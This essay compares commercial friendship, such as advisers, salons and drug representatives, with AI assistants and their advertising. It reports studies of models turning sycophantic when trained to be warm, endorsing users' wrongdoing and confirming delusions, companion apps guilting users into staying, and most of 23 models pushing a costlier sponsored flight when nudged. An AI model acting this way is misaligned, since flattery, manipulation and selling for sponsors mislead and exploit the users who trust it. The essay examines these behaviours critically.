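The model gives a less favorable picture of advisers when clients hold mistaken beliefs. Suppose clients expect technology shares to return 6 percentage points more than a bank deposit, and expect only 4 points more from a fund of equal risk that will actually do better. Managers charge a constant fraction of the extra return clients expect, and clients invest more where they expect more. The fee and the sum invested are each 1.5 times as high for the technology fund, so it earns the manager 2.25 times as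 much. A manager who corrected her clients' beliefs would therefore reduce her own income.

Concern for reputation discourages pandering, because clients who lose money on technology shares will later think less of the manager who bought them. When clients trust all managers equally, the model has no equilibrium in which every manager panders. Fees are then zero, so a manager loses nothing today by buying the unfashionable fund and may seem more skilled later. When each client is completely attached to one manager, pandering can be profitable if managers care little enough about the future or if luck makes skill hard to see. Gennaioli and colleagues could solve this part of the model exactly only for these two extremes and had to approximate the cases in between.

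In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested how advisers handle mistaken clients. They sent trained "mystery shoppers" on more than 250 visits to advisers in the Boston area to ask how to invest retirement savings. Some shoppers wanted to chase funds that had recently done well, or held a lot of stock in the company they worked for. Others already had a sensible portfolio of low-fee, diversified index funds, which follow the market.

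Schoar (2015) reported in her own summary in *Middle Class Economics Forum* that the advisers on average failed to correct the mistakes, and seemed to exaggerate them when that made it easier to sell funds with higher fees. They encouraged index funds in 7.5% of the meetings and strongly pushed actively managed funds, which cost more, in 50%. Fiduciary advisers, who are legally required to act in the client's interest, gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers.

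The advisers went along with clients who were chasing returns but contradicted those whose cheap portfolios were already fine. In both cases they pushed clients towards higher fees, so they benefited from agreeing only when the client's mistake was profitable for them.

The shoppers were also strangers on a first visit, so the audit shows how advisers who live on fees treat people who can't tell good advice from bad, but not whether the advice gets worse once the client becomes a friend. The laboratory evidence suggests that a trusting client will put up with more, and the audit suggests that many advisers would take advantage of that, but neither study followed clients as they grew fonder of an adviser.

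### What this predicts for an assistant

An assistant costs the same however much its user trusts it, so its maker can't charge more for trust, as Anna does with her half point. But the maker could offer lower quality instead. A client in the model doesn't mind whether half a point goes to Anna's fee or is lost because she picks slightly worse shares. By the same reasoning, a user who trusts one assistant more than another would stay with it even if the rival's answers were somewhat better. Training on user ratings can also create an incentive to pander, by rewarding flattery much as fees reward a manager for selling fashionable funds.

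Commercial friendship research therefore predicts that warmth makes people rely on an assistant more without making it more accurate, and that an assistant earns more trust by agreeing with users than by correcting them. The trial by Kirk and colleagues fits the prediction about warmth, as does an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which participants thought a caring chatbot performed better than a formal one. Neither study tested whether the answers were right.

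### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style, and trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models, ranging from small to large, on the result. The rewriting instructions, published in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every fact the same and make the reply read as if written to "a trusted friend".

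The researchers then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers about general trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Some questions included an added sentence in which the user mentioned a feeling, said something about her relationship with the chatbot, or stated a wrong answer she believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

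| Type of question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All plain questions, adjusted average | 7.4 |
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| User says she is sad | 11.9 |
| User expresses admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and a feeling | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, so an extra 7 points is a large increase. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might describe it as fascinating and "an interesting response".

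This is worse than the financial advice research predicted, which was only that warmth would not improve accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a reason that has more to do with friendship than with money. People who want to stay on good terms soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other. Models learn from text that people wrote, in which warm language and reluctance to contradict often go together, so training a model to use warm language may also make it reluctant to contradict users. Boston's advisers stood to earn money from their bad advice, but no one stood to earn anything from the warm models' mistakes.

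Several checks point to warmth as the cause. Three of the models given the same training on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style stayed about as accurate as before, and one of them improved. Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap to 7.0 points. Apart from the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Such tests can evidently miss this kind of loss in accuracy, so the steady test scores in Kirk and colleagues' trial are less reassuring than they looked.

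The salon analogy fits less well with the results for what users said about the relationship. Expressing closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference to the gap between warm and original models, and expressing admiration or deference narrowed it. Only sadness clearly widened it. So the harm came from the model's manner, and a fond user did not get worse answers than an indifferent one. A single added sentence is a poor substitute for a year of nightly conversations. Still, on this evidence, an attached user's problem is more likely to be believing the answers than getting worse ones.

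Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models only for warmth, whereas a company would normally train for accuracy at the same time. Their results therefore probably overstate how much accuracy a finished product would lose by being made warmer. All five models also date from 2024, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Their lower error rates may give them only limited protection, though, because the relative increase in errors was largest on the tasks where the original models had made the fewest.

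### Hearing that one is right

People often ask assistants questions that have no textbook answer, such as whether they were wrong to shout at a sister. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people on questions of this kind. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the user described deception or something illegal. This figure is relative, so if people had sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, the models would have done so in about 60.

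The Decoder reports one of the milder cases, in which someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o said the person had done nothing wrong, praised their intention to clean up, and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

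Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people on the effects of such answers. Some participants read replies to a described conflict, and others discussed a conflict of their own with an AI. After a single exchange with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. This is close to the pandering in *Money Doctors*, except that the participants had no history with the AI. Agreement seems to create trust without the years that a stylist needs.

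But strangers on Reddit are a harsh standard, because they owe the poster nothing and enjoy criticising people. A hairdresser who hears about a client's quarrel with her sister will probably take the client's side, and so will most friends. If Cheng and colleagues had compared the models with hairdressers, the gap would probably have been smaller, and part of what looks like a fault in AI might be ordinary friendly behaviour. However, a hairdresser's client usually hears other opinions, including her sister's, and a friend who always takes her side is not the best judge of whether she should apologise.

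### Attachment and false beliefs in real conversations

The experiments last minutes, and participants know they are being studied. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used an AI model, instead of reading the conversations themselves, to look for ways the assistant might have led users astray. In what the paper calls reality distortion, the assistant confirms or encourages a false picture of the world. In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions, for instance by sending a partner messages exactly as the assistant wrote them.

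The model also rated how attached the user seemed, on four levels from none to severe. Mild attachment means pleasant routines and a sense of self that doesn't depend on the AI, which would describe most people's feelings about a good hairdresser. A moderately attached user might say that the AI understands her better than anyone, and a severely attached user might say that she doesn't know who she is without it. The researchers analyzed 4,150 conversations from the two upper levels more closely. If those were all the conversations at these levels, they made up about 0.3% of the total.

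Distortion became more common as attachment rose. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, more attached users were also more likely to show signs of actual harm, such as adopting a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. Of the four risk factors studied, attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links to such harm.

This fits the prediction that people check advice less when they are fond of the adviser, but other explanations fit too. Someone in crisis may be both more attached and more easily convinced. Long conversations also give more room for both declarations of love and conspiracy theories. The same AI model rated both things, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is weaker agreement than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a one-level error can mean confusing mild attachment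 with none.

The most common route to a false belief was "sycophantic validation", the paper's term for the assistant confirming a suspicion the user already had, such as that relatives or the police were watching them. The assistant sometimes did this in capital letters, but it seldom made things up. Users then built on the answer and asked again, and most of these conversations escalated. Users rarely checked the claims against anything else. This is the closest the research comes to observing people fail to check advice, but the conversations were selected because the assistant had gone along with the user, so they would mostly exclude users who pushed back and got a sensible correction.

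Severe reality distortion was rare, at 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 cases a day. Moderate or severe distortion of some kind was possible in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. The people most at risk are therefore using a general assistant for the purposes that companion apps advertise.

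Companion apps may be worse, though the evidence isn't directly comparable. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. They found some sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the histories and observable harm in 10.5%. Some users had lost confidence in their own judgement. But only 9.8% of the users' messages showed overreliance, and a history could run to thousands of messages, so a single evening of such messages was enough to include a history in the 63.2%.

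### Whether users notice bad advice

Advisers who pander can still lose clients who eventually see the results. Ratings from Claude's users suggest that something similar happens with assistants, but only some of the time. *Who's in Charge?* examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as the pandering account predicts. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief.

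The share fell well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. A typical complaint about a message the assistant had drafted was "it wasn't me". People hold bad advice against an assistant when they discover it was bad, much as a hairdresser's client won't forgive a fringe she hates. But if the advice leaves them with a false belief that feels like an insight, they have no reason to complain.

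The same paper includes a test that goes against the prediction. Companies often train assistants with a preference model, a second AI model that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. If people like being agreed with, it should favour replies that agree. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to tempt an assistant into overstepping, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model of the kind used to train Claude to pick the best answer. Picking by its scores neither noticeably raised nor lowered the share of overstepping answers. This preference model had been trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a company can apparently build a reward that doesn't encourage pandering.

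Users' trust in a chatbot's performance may also depend less on affection than the financial evidence implies. *Digital Companionship* found that Replika and ChatGPT users reported equal trust, which weakens the idea that friendship makes people credulous. But equal trust isn't very reassuring about accuracy unless the two chatbots were equally good at answering questions.

Newer models could have made much of this out of date, but the evidence for that is weak. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with users far more often than people did. In the rated Claude conversations, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. The researchers aren't confident that the models caused the increase. As assistants get better at ordinary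 tasks, fewer people have a reason to rate those conversations negatively, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Users may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant, which would produce more of these conversations even if the assistant's behaviour hadn't changed.

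## Selling through friendship, and how customers react

People who sell through friendship are more open about making money from the relationship than a financial adviser, whose trusting clients may never look at the fees they pay. At a home party, the host shows her friends a company's kitchenware or cosmetics and earns something on whatever they buy. The guests know this, and many still buy things they don't need.

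### Why people buy from friends

Frenzen and Davis (1990), in *Purchasing Behavior in Embedded Markets*, studied home parties and found that people were more likely to buy when they had a strong tie to the seller and when they felt indebted to her. They argue that such buyers get value from both the product and the relationship. Suppose a bowl costs £10 and is worth £8 to a guest. She wouldn't buy it in a shop, but if pleasing her friend is worth another £3 to her, she buys it at the party and feels £1 better off. Her friend can therefore sell her a bowl that is somewhat more expensive, or somewhat worse, than she would accept in a shop.

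Refusing a friend is also harder. People rarely mind leaving a shop without buying anything, but a guest who buys nothing in a friend's living room may feel mean for days. She may also already owe the friend a favour. Ingram and Zou point out that friends leave the terms of repayment vague when they do each other favours, so the guest can't tell whether buying a bowl would make up for last month's babysitting.

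Lan's *Networking Capitalism* found that direct-selling distributors in Taiwan built their business mostly on acquaintances rather than close friends. They made up for the weaker tie by making the sale personal, which Lan describes as emotional labour.

Friendly conversation can also reward customers for their loyalty, and it costs a restaurant much less than a free dessert. *Loyal customers' tipping points of spending for services* (Teichmann, 2021) examined the spending of 309 restaurant customers and 252 hotel guests. Spending rose with loyalty up to a point and then fell, apparently because very loyal customers felt the business owed them something. Warm, personal conversation offset much of this decline, and in an experiment with 295 people it worked best on those who believe strongly in returning good treatment.

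Buying from friends can be good for the buyer. Ingram and Zou cite research by DiMaggio and Louch, who found that Americans buy from people they know more often when a purchase is rare and risky, and that they are happier with such purchases when they do. A friend has a reason not to sell someone a bad car, because the two will see each other again.

### The drug representative's dinner

*Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007) describes how drug companies' sales representatives use friendship to win doctors over. Fugh-Berman is a physician who researches drug marketing, and Ahari is a former representative who became a critic. The number of representatives in the United States rose from 38,000 in 1995 to 100,000 in 2005. Ahari learned in training that a doctor at a company dinner was there with a friend, but the representative was there with a client.

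Drug representatives would look round a doctor's office for a tennis racquet or a family photograph and ask about it. Afterwards they usually typed the children's names and birthdays into a database. They could ask a friendly doctor for prescriptions as a favour. They were businesslike with doctors who regarded the relationship as a trade, and they gave sceptical doctors reprints from medical journals. Many prescribers received pens and mugs, and heavy prescribers got better presents, such as silk ties or golf bags.

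The drug companies could check whether all this was working. Pharmacies sold prescription records, without patients' names, to data firms. The drug companies bought the records from these firms and used them to rank each doctor from one to ten by how many prescriptions the doctor wrote.

In a survey of 2,608 physicians, 74% found what drug representatives told them at least somewhat useful, but only 9% thought it very accurate. Fugh-Berman and Ahari say the visits still changed prescribing. If so, the friendship can't have worked mainly by making doctors believe everything they heard. Obligation and convenience probably account for much of the effect, since a doctor who doubts the sales talk still has the samples in the cupboard and the drug's name on the mug.

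Fugh-Berman and Ahari can't say how much of the effect came from friendship and how much from the samples, gifts and reprints. Both opposed the practice, and Ahari testified in a lawsuit over New Hampshire's ban on selling prescription data. But the companies paid about $150,000 a year for each representative who visited family doctors, so they evidently believed the combination worked.

An AI assistant could use some of these methods much more easily than others. It can remember the names of a user's children without anyone typing them in later. But it gives up nothing by helping, so users have less reason to feel indebted to it, and they can ignore its suggestions without an awkward silence. Users still seem to be somewhat polite to assistants, judging by the goodbyes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Even so, an assistant would probably sell less through obligation and guilt than a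 friend does, and more through lowered suspicion.

### The strain on the seller

Selling to friends is uncomfortable for the seller as well. Grayson's *Friendship versus Business in Marketing Relationships* reports a survey of 685 direct-selling agents, who sell for a company outside shops, often to people they know. Friendship can help an agent's business, but the agents also felt role conflict, the strain of being expected to be a friend and a businessperson at once, which undid part of the gain. The conflict seemed worse when a friendship had turned into a business relationship than the other way round.

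Users of AI assistants, like a hairdresser's clients, start as customers, so selling should bother them less than it would if the friendship had come first. Someone who opened ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet and later grew fond of it should mind its commercial side less than a sales pitch from an old school friend.

Ingram and Zou would expect the opposite. They draw on Silver's historical argument that people value markets partly because buying and selling is free of personal feeling, and conclude that friendship entering business unsettles people more than money entering friendship. Grayson has survey data and they have mostly an argument, so I would give Grayson more weight here. But Grayson asked sellers about their own strain, not customers about what they will tolerate.

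An assistant also may not start as a business in its users' eyes. ChatGPT carried no advertisements for about its first three years, and most of its users paid nothing. For someone who had confided in the free version since 2023, the selling came late, as it does when a friend starts hosting sales parties. People who joined after the ads began in February 2026 met the commercial side on the first day or soon after. If Grayson's pattern holds for customers, the ads should annoy the earlier users more than the later ones, which OpenAI could easily check.

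Grayson's survey also suggests that a company selling through a friendly assistant might keep the full commercial benefit of friendship, where a human seller would lose some of it to role conflict. An agent who feels bad about pushing a £60 face cream on her sister-in-law may let the subject drop, but a language model has no friendship to protect, so role conflict can't hold it back.

Work by marketing researcher Lisa Beeler complicates this. Ohio University's *When you want your friends to also be customers* (2020) reports that agents who felt more conflict about selling to friends were more likely to quit, but were also better at winning customers. Beeler suggests that sellers need to notice the conflict to act carefully. Agents who identified closely with their company felt less of it, which she sees as a risk. The conflict may therefore make sellers tactful as well as restrained, and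 an AI assistant that doesn't feel it could sell clumsily. Grayson's survey also covered agents who were still selling, so it probably missed those who had quit because of the conflict.

### When the motive shows

Marit Anti ran experiments in which customers with different kinds of relationship to a company learned of a price rise that seemed purely self-interested. According to BI Norwegian Business School's summary of the results, customers in a commercial friendship reacted with anger and disappointment, and wanted to end the relationship and speak badly of the company to others. They knew that companies exist to make money, but they had come to expect some care from this one, and the price rise broke that expectation.

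Pankaj Aggarwal, another marketing researcher, found something similar in experiments published in 2004. Participants read about a company with which they had either a caring, communal relationship or a plain exchange of money for service, then imagined asking it for special help. When the company charged both groups the same fee for the help, the communal group thought worse of it than the exchange group did, since they had reason to find the fee insulting.

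These results seem to conflict with the finding by Osakwe and colleagues that closer customers of South African corner shops tolerated more mistakes. I think the difference is the motive customers see. People forgive friends for accidents such as a wrong order, but a price rise made only to increase profit is deliberate, and it suggests that the friendliness was for show. If George had raised the price of coffee at Kappy's because his supplier had raised prices, his regulars would probably have sympathised. If they had thought he was doing it because widows had nowhere else to go, they would have been angrier than a passing motorist would.

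Exploiting a kindness can also cause offence. In *With a little profitable help from my friends*, Arnestad, Glambek and Selart (2024) study favours that people do out of goodwill and others then profit from, and they describe the profit as inconsistent with the relationship. Users often do small favours for an AI assistant's maker, such as rating replies. Most probably don't see this as a kindness, but an attached user might.

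If this is right, people who are attached to an assistant should be unusually patient with wrong answers and outages, and unusually angry when its maker seems to be profiting from their attachment. The GPT-4o protests loosely fit the second prediction, though those users objected mainly to losing a model. A salon owner who cuts hair is both the friend and the business, so a client who is furious about the price can't easily stay fond of her. But as the protests suggest, users can be furious with OpenAI and still love the model, so their anger may not weaken the attachment at all, and may make them feel that they and the model are on the same side.

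### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

ChatGPT is the first large test of selling inside an assistant. In January 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that ads would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations, and the company would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The ads started on 9 February in the United States, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as sponsored units separate from the answer. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day.

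The ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers in late August.

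ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the time, so a billion dollars came to about a dollar a year each, which is a weaker reason to push products at people than it sounds. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. OpenAI still had far more to gain from a user who liked the product enough to pay for it than from one who clicked on ads, though the gap has probably narrowed since August.

OpenAI's competitors have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collects the companies' official positions as of May 2026, and the table adds later or separate statements by OpenAI and Google.

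| Assistant | Ads beside conversations | What its maker has said |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | Labelled, separate from the answer, no influence on it |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Separate from the answer |
| Gemini (Google) | None as of January 2026 | "No current plans" for any |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None | Will stay ad-free, with no sponsored answers and no unrequested product placement |

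Google's reason for keeping ads out of Gemini is close to the argument about commercial friendship. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, told an interviewer that an assistant that knows a lot about its user has to give "unbiased and unadulterated" advice, as heise online's *Google* reported. However, Google has put ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, since October 2024, according to Search Engine Journal. It seems to treat a search as a service encounter and an assistant as a relationship. PPC Land's *Why Google won't put ads in Gemini* notes that marketers immediately asked how long Google's "current" position would last.

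Companies can also take a commission. OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with merchants paying a small fee on each completed purchase. It said the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. A commission resembles a direct seller's earnings more than ad revenue does, because the company earns it only if the user buys. This gives the company a stronger interest in what the assistant recommends.

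### What a confiding user is worth

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's ads are chosen by a system separate from the model that writes its replies. The system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads, and a second language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. The salon equivalent would be a poster on the wall that changes according to what the client tells her stylist.

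What a user tells the assistant matters because OpenAI sells the ad space by auction and weights each bid by how relevant the ad is. In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies the bid by the relevance, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. In an invented example, a user asks about Lisbon, and a travel insurer bids £2 a click with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 0.8. A family-holiday firm bids £1 with a relevance of 0.3, for a score of 0.3. The insurer wins and pays 75p a click. Now suppose the user has mentioned that she is taking two toddlers. The holiday firm's relevance and score both rise to 0.9, so it wins and pays 89p a click, and the user is probably more likely to click. Her remark has made the conversation more valuable to OpenAI, although she only mentioned the toddlers to get better advice.

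ChatGPT's ad targeting is fairly close to the drug representative's database. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system considers the context and intent of the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, signals from the user's wider use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that advertisers can also send OpenAI data on who went on to buy, so that both can see which ads worked, much as drug companies tracked prescriptions. Two important differences are that advertisers get only totals, and that users can switch personalisation off or delete the data, whereas doctors could not delete details such as their children's birthdays from the representative's database.

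OpenAI also tries to keep ads away from intimate conversations. Its help page rules them out near personal health, mental health and politics, and the company doesn't show them to accounts it believes belong to minors. At launch, the rule covered "sensitive or regulated topics" in general. But Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* compared versions of the policy and found that in April OpenAI wrote that it no longer blocked medical, legal and financial advice by default. A spokesperson said that such ads would appear only in limited circumstances. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August the rules had changed four times since March. OpenAI's *Ad policies* allow limited numbers of financial, legal and healthcare advertisers with the company's approval, and exclude dating, gambling and alcohol.

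Keeping ads out of sad conversations protects people when they are most vulnerable, but the trust built in those conversations could still make later ads more persuasive. A drug representative didn't need to mention the drug over dinner, because the doctor would remember the dinner when he next wrote a prescription. Similarly, a user who discussed her divorce with ChatGPT on Tuesday may be more inclined to trust an ad under an answer about mattresses on Thursday. Nobody has measured whether this happens. A "sponsored" label and a separate box should weaken the effect, since they separate the ad from the assistant's own words.

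ChatGPT comes closer to a friend's recommendation when users pass it an ad and ask questions about it, because the assistant they trust then talks about the product. OpenAI's rule that ads don't influence answers should also apply, but a failure would matter most here.

### How users have reacted so far

OpenAI said in March that its consumer trust measures showed no impact from the ads and that few people dismissed them. This goes against the prediction from Anti's experiments and fits the prediction from Grayson's survey that people accept selling more easily in a relationship that began as business. The evidence is fairly weak because OpenAI published no figures, the ads had been running for only six weeks, and people can ignore an ad without dismissing it.

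The ads also mostly don't reach the people the prediction is about. Attached users are probably more likely than most to pay for ChatGPT, as GPT-4o's last users had to, and people on the Plus plan or above see no ads. Other attached users may have upgraded because of the ads, which would count as a success in OpenAI's figures. A better test would follow free users who talk to ChatGPT about their private lives and compare them with those who ask it about spreadsheets.

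Advertisers' figures are slightly more informative about whether the setting helps sell products. One measurement company reported that WeightWatchers spent 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through its paid search ads. Trust in the assistant could explain this, but so could cheap ad space on a new platform, or people often having half decided to buy something when they ask ChatGPT for help. OpenAI also chose which results to publicise.

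The loudest objections have come from commentators. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first ads "harmless enough" and compared them to Google's 25 years earlier, but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and buying models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if its maker trained it to earn advertising money. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models that way. Anti's customers became angry when they saw self-interest, and ads kept separate from the answers show users little of it. Users would react strongly if they discovered that sponsors had been shaping the answers.

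### When a model has instructions to sell

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports an experiment by Wu and co-workers (not the Wu who studied the GPT-4o posts) on whether language models would let sponsors shape their answers if the company running them asked. The researchers gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it.

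This is what one would expect from a seller without role conflict. A travel agent would at least feel awkward about doubling the fare of a client of ten years, and might quietly mention the cheaper flight. But a minority of the models did not go along with the sponsor, and their training must have restrained them. A company that trains a model to put the user first can apparently give it some of the restraint that friendship gives a person. A company can also leave out that training, and users would have a hard time telling.

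The experiment shows what models will do under such instructions, but it doesn't show that any company gives them. In the system OpenAI has published, the model doesn't handle the ads. The closest human parallel is a salon owner who tells her stylists to push the expensive conditioner. Whether they do depends partly on how she pays them.

*Just Ask for a Table* also reports that a request of about thirty tokens (some two dozen words) asking for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This helps suspicious users, but someone who trusts her assistant like a friend is the least likely to ask for a table, just as few people at a home party ask to see the shop price.

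### Guilt at the door

Companion apps have gone further and used guilt directly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two co-workers examined about 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot answered with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something interesting she would miss, or writing as though it were holding on to her.

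They then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with an AI and tried to leave. After the goodbye, the manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement as an ordinary farewell. The baseline was small, because most people send little or nothing after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't, and some people evidently stayed to argue.

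In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. Clingy or coercive chatbot replies provoked the strongest reactions. Anti found the same reactions among customers who had caught a friendly company acting in its own interest. So the anger doesn't require a human, and probably requires only that the user expected some care and then saw that it served the company.

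People can feel awkward about leaving a companion app that acts hurt, whether or not it has done them any favours. I had expected guilt to be the least effective method for an assistant, because a chatbot gives nothing up, but that was too optimistic for companion apps.

The goodbye study didn't cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and there seems to be no equivalent count for assistants. Assistants often end a reply with another question, which can prolong a conversation but doesn't make users feel guilty for leaving. Their makers have little reason to copy the companion apps when users pay a flat subscription, but they have more reason when they sell advertising, because longer conversations have room for more ads. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent addresses this incentive, and outsiders could check it by comparing how ChatGPT replies to goodbyes on the free plan and on a plan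 without ads.

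## Whether disclosure protects the client

When an adviser has something to sell, the usual remedy is to require him to disclose it. OpenAI labels the ads in ChatGPT, and governments increasingly want chatbots to tell people that they are machines. A company can disclose several different facts, including that the user is talking to a machine, that it earns money if she follows a suggestion, or that it designed the assistant to be warm and keep her talking. A salon client knows that her stylist is human and roughly how the stylist makes a living, but she may not know that the owner trains new staff in small talk.

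Research on human advisers deals mostly with financial conflicts of interest, in which giving the best advice would cost the adviser money. Disclosing the conflict is meant to lead the client to discount the advice.

### What advisers do after confessing

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects clients, using jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or clients, and clients had to guess how much money was in each of six jars. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Before guessing, clients read an adviser's suggestion and saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

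A client earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, so a guess off by more than $5 earned nothing. Some advisers earned money on the same scale. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the client guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. If a jar held $15.58, a guess of $15.50 earned the client $5 and a conflicted adviser nothing, while a guess of $21 earned the client nothing and the adviser $5.50. In one of the two conflicted groups, clients got a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser earned money.

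| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, client not told | Paid for high guesses, client told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

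Clients who knew about the conflict did discount the advice. Their guesses differed from it by $7.64 on average, against $5.17 for clients who didn't know. But their advisers had raised the suggestions by $4, so discounting them by about $2.50 more wasn't enough to compensate. The clients' errors clearly grew, while the changes in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

The warned clients guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, but they still did badly because they were paid for each guess, and their guesses missed by more in both directions. People also tended to underestimate the jars when nobody was pushing them to guess high, so inflated advice sometimes made their guesses more accurate. When Cain corrected for this by treating the unconflicted advisers' estimates as the true values, the warned clients still earned less than the unwarned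 ones ($1.42 against $1.89).

A second experiment in the dissertation, with 261 people, comes a little closer to a real service relationship because each client kept the same adviser for four rounds. Clients estimated the sale prices of local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394.

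*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on the researchers' two explanations for the worse advice. An adviser may exaggerate because he expects the client to discount what he says, or because he feels less guilty after warning her. An AI model has no guilt to relieve, but training could still reward exaggeration. If a label made users click less on sponsored suggestions, and a company trained its system on clicks, the system could learn to push harder to compensate. OpenAI says its ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, this wouldn't happen in the answers themselves.

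People also find it surprisingly hard to disregard a number they have read. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after suggesting a figure 50% above or below the true one. They told some of the students that the figure came from someone trying to get them to answer too high or too low. The students' answers followed the suggested figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

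### Pressure on the client

Disclosure can also make it harder to refuse advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments with strangers, mostly recruited on the street in Pittsburgh and on a university campus. In the first, 120 people advised another 120 on which of two lotteries to enter. Each lottery was a roll of a die that won a small prize. Nearly everyone preferred lottery A, which people in a pilot study would have paid about $30 to enter, compared with $11 for lottery B. Advisers with a conflict of interest got to roll for a prize themselves only if the client chose B, and most of them recommended it. Some had to write on the advice form that they would benefit if the client chose B.

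The table shows how many clients chose the worse lottery in four of the experiments.

| What the client knew | Chose the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| *Small prizes* | |
| The adviser had no conflict | 7% |
| Conflict, client not told | 42% |
| Adviser told the client | 76% |
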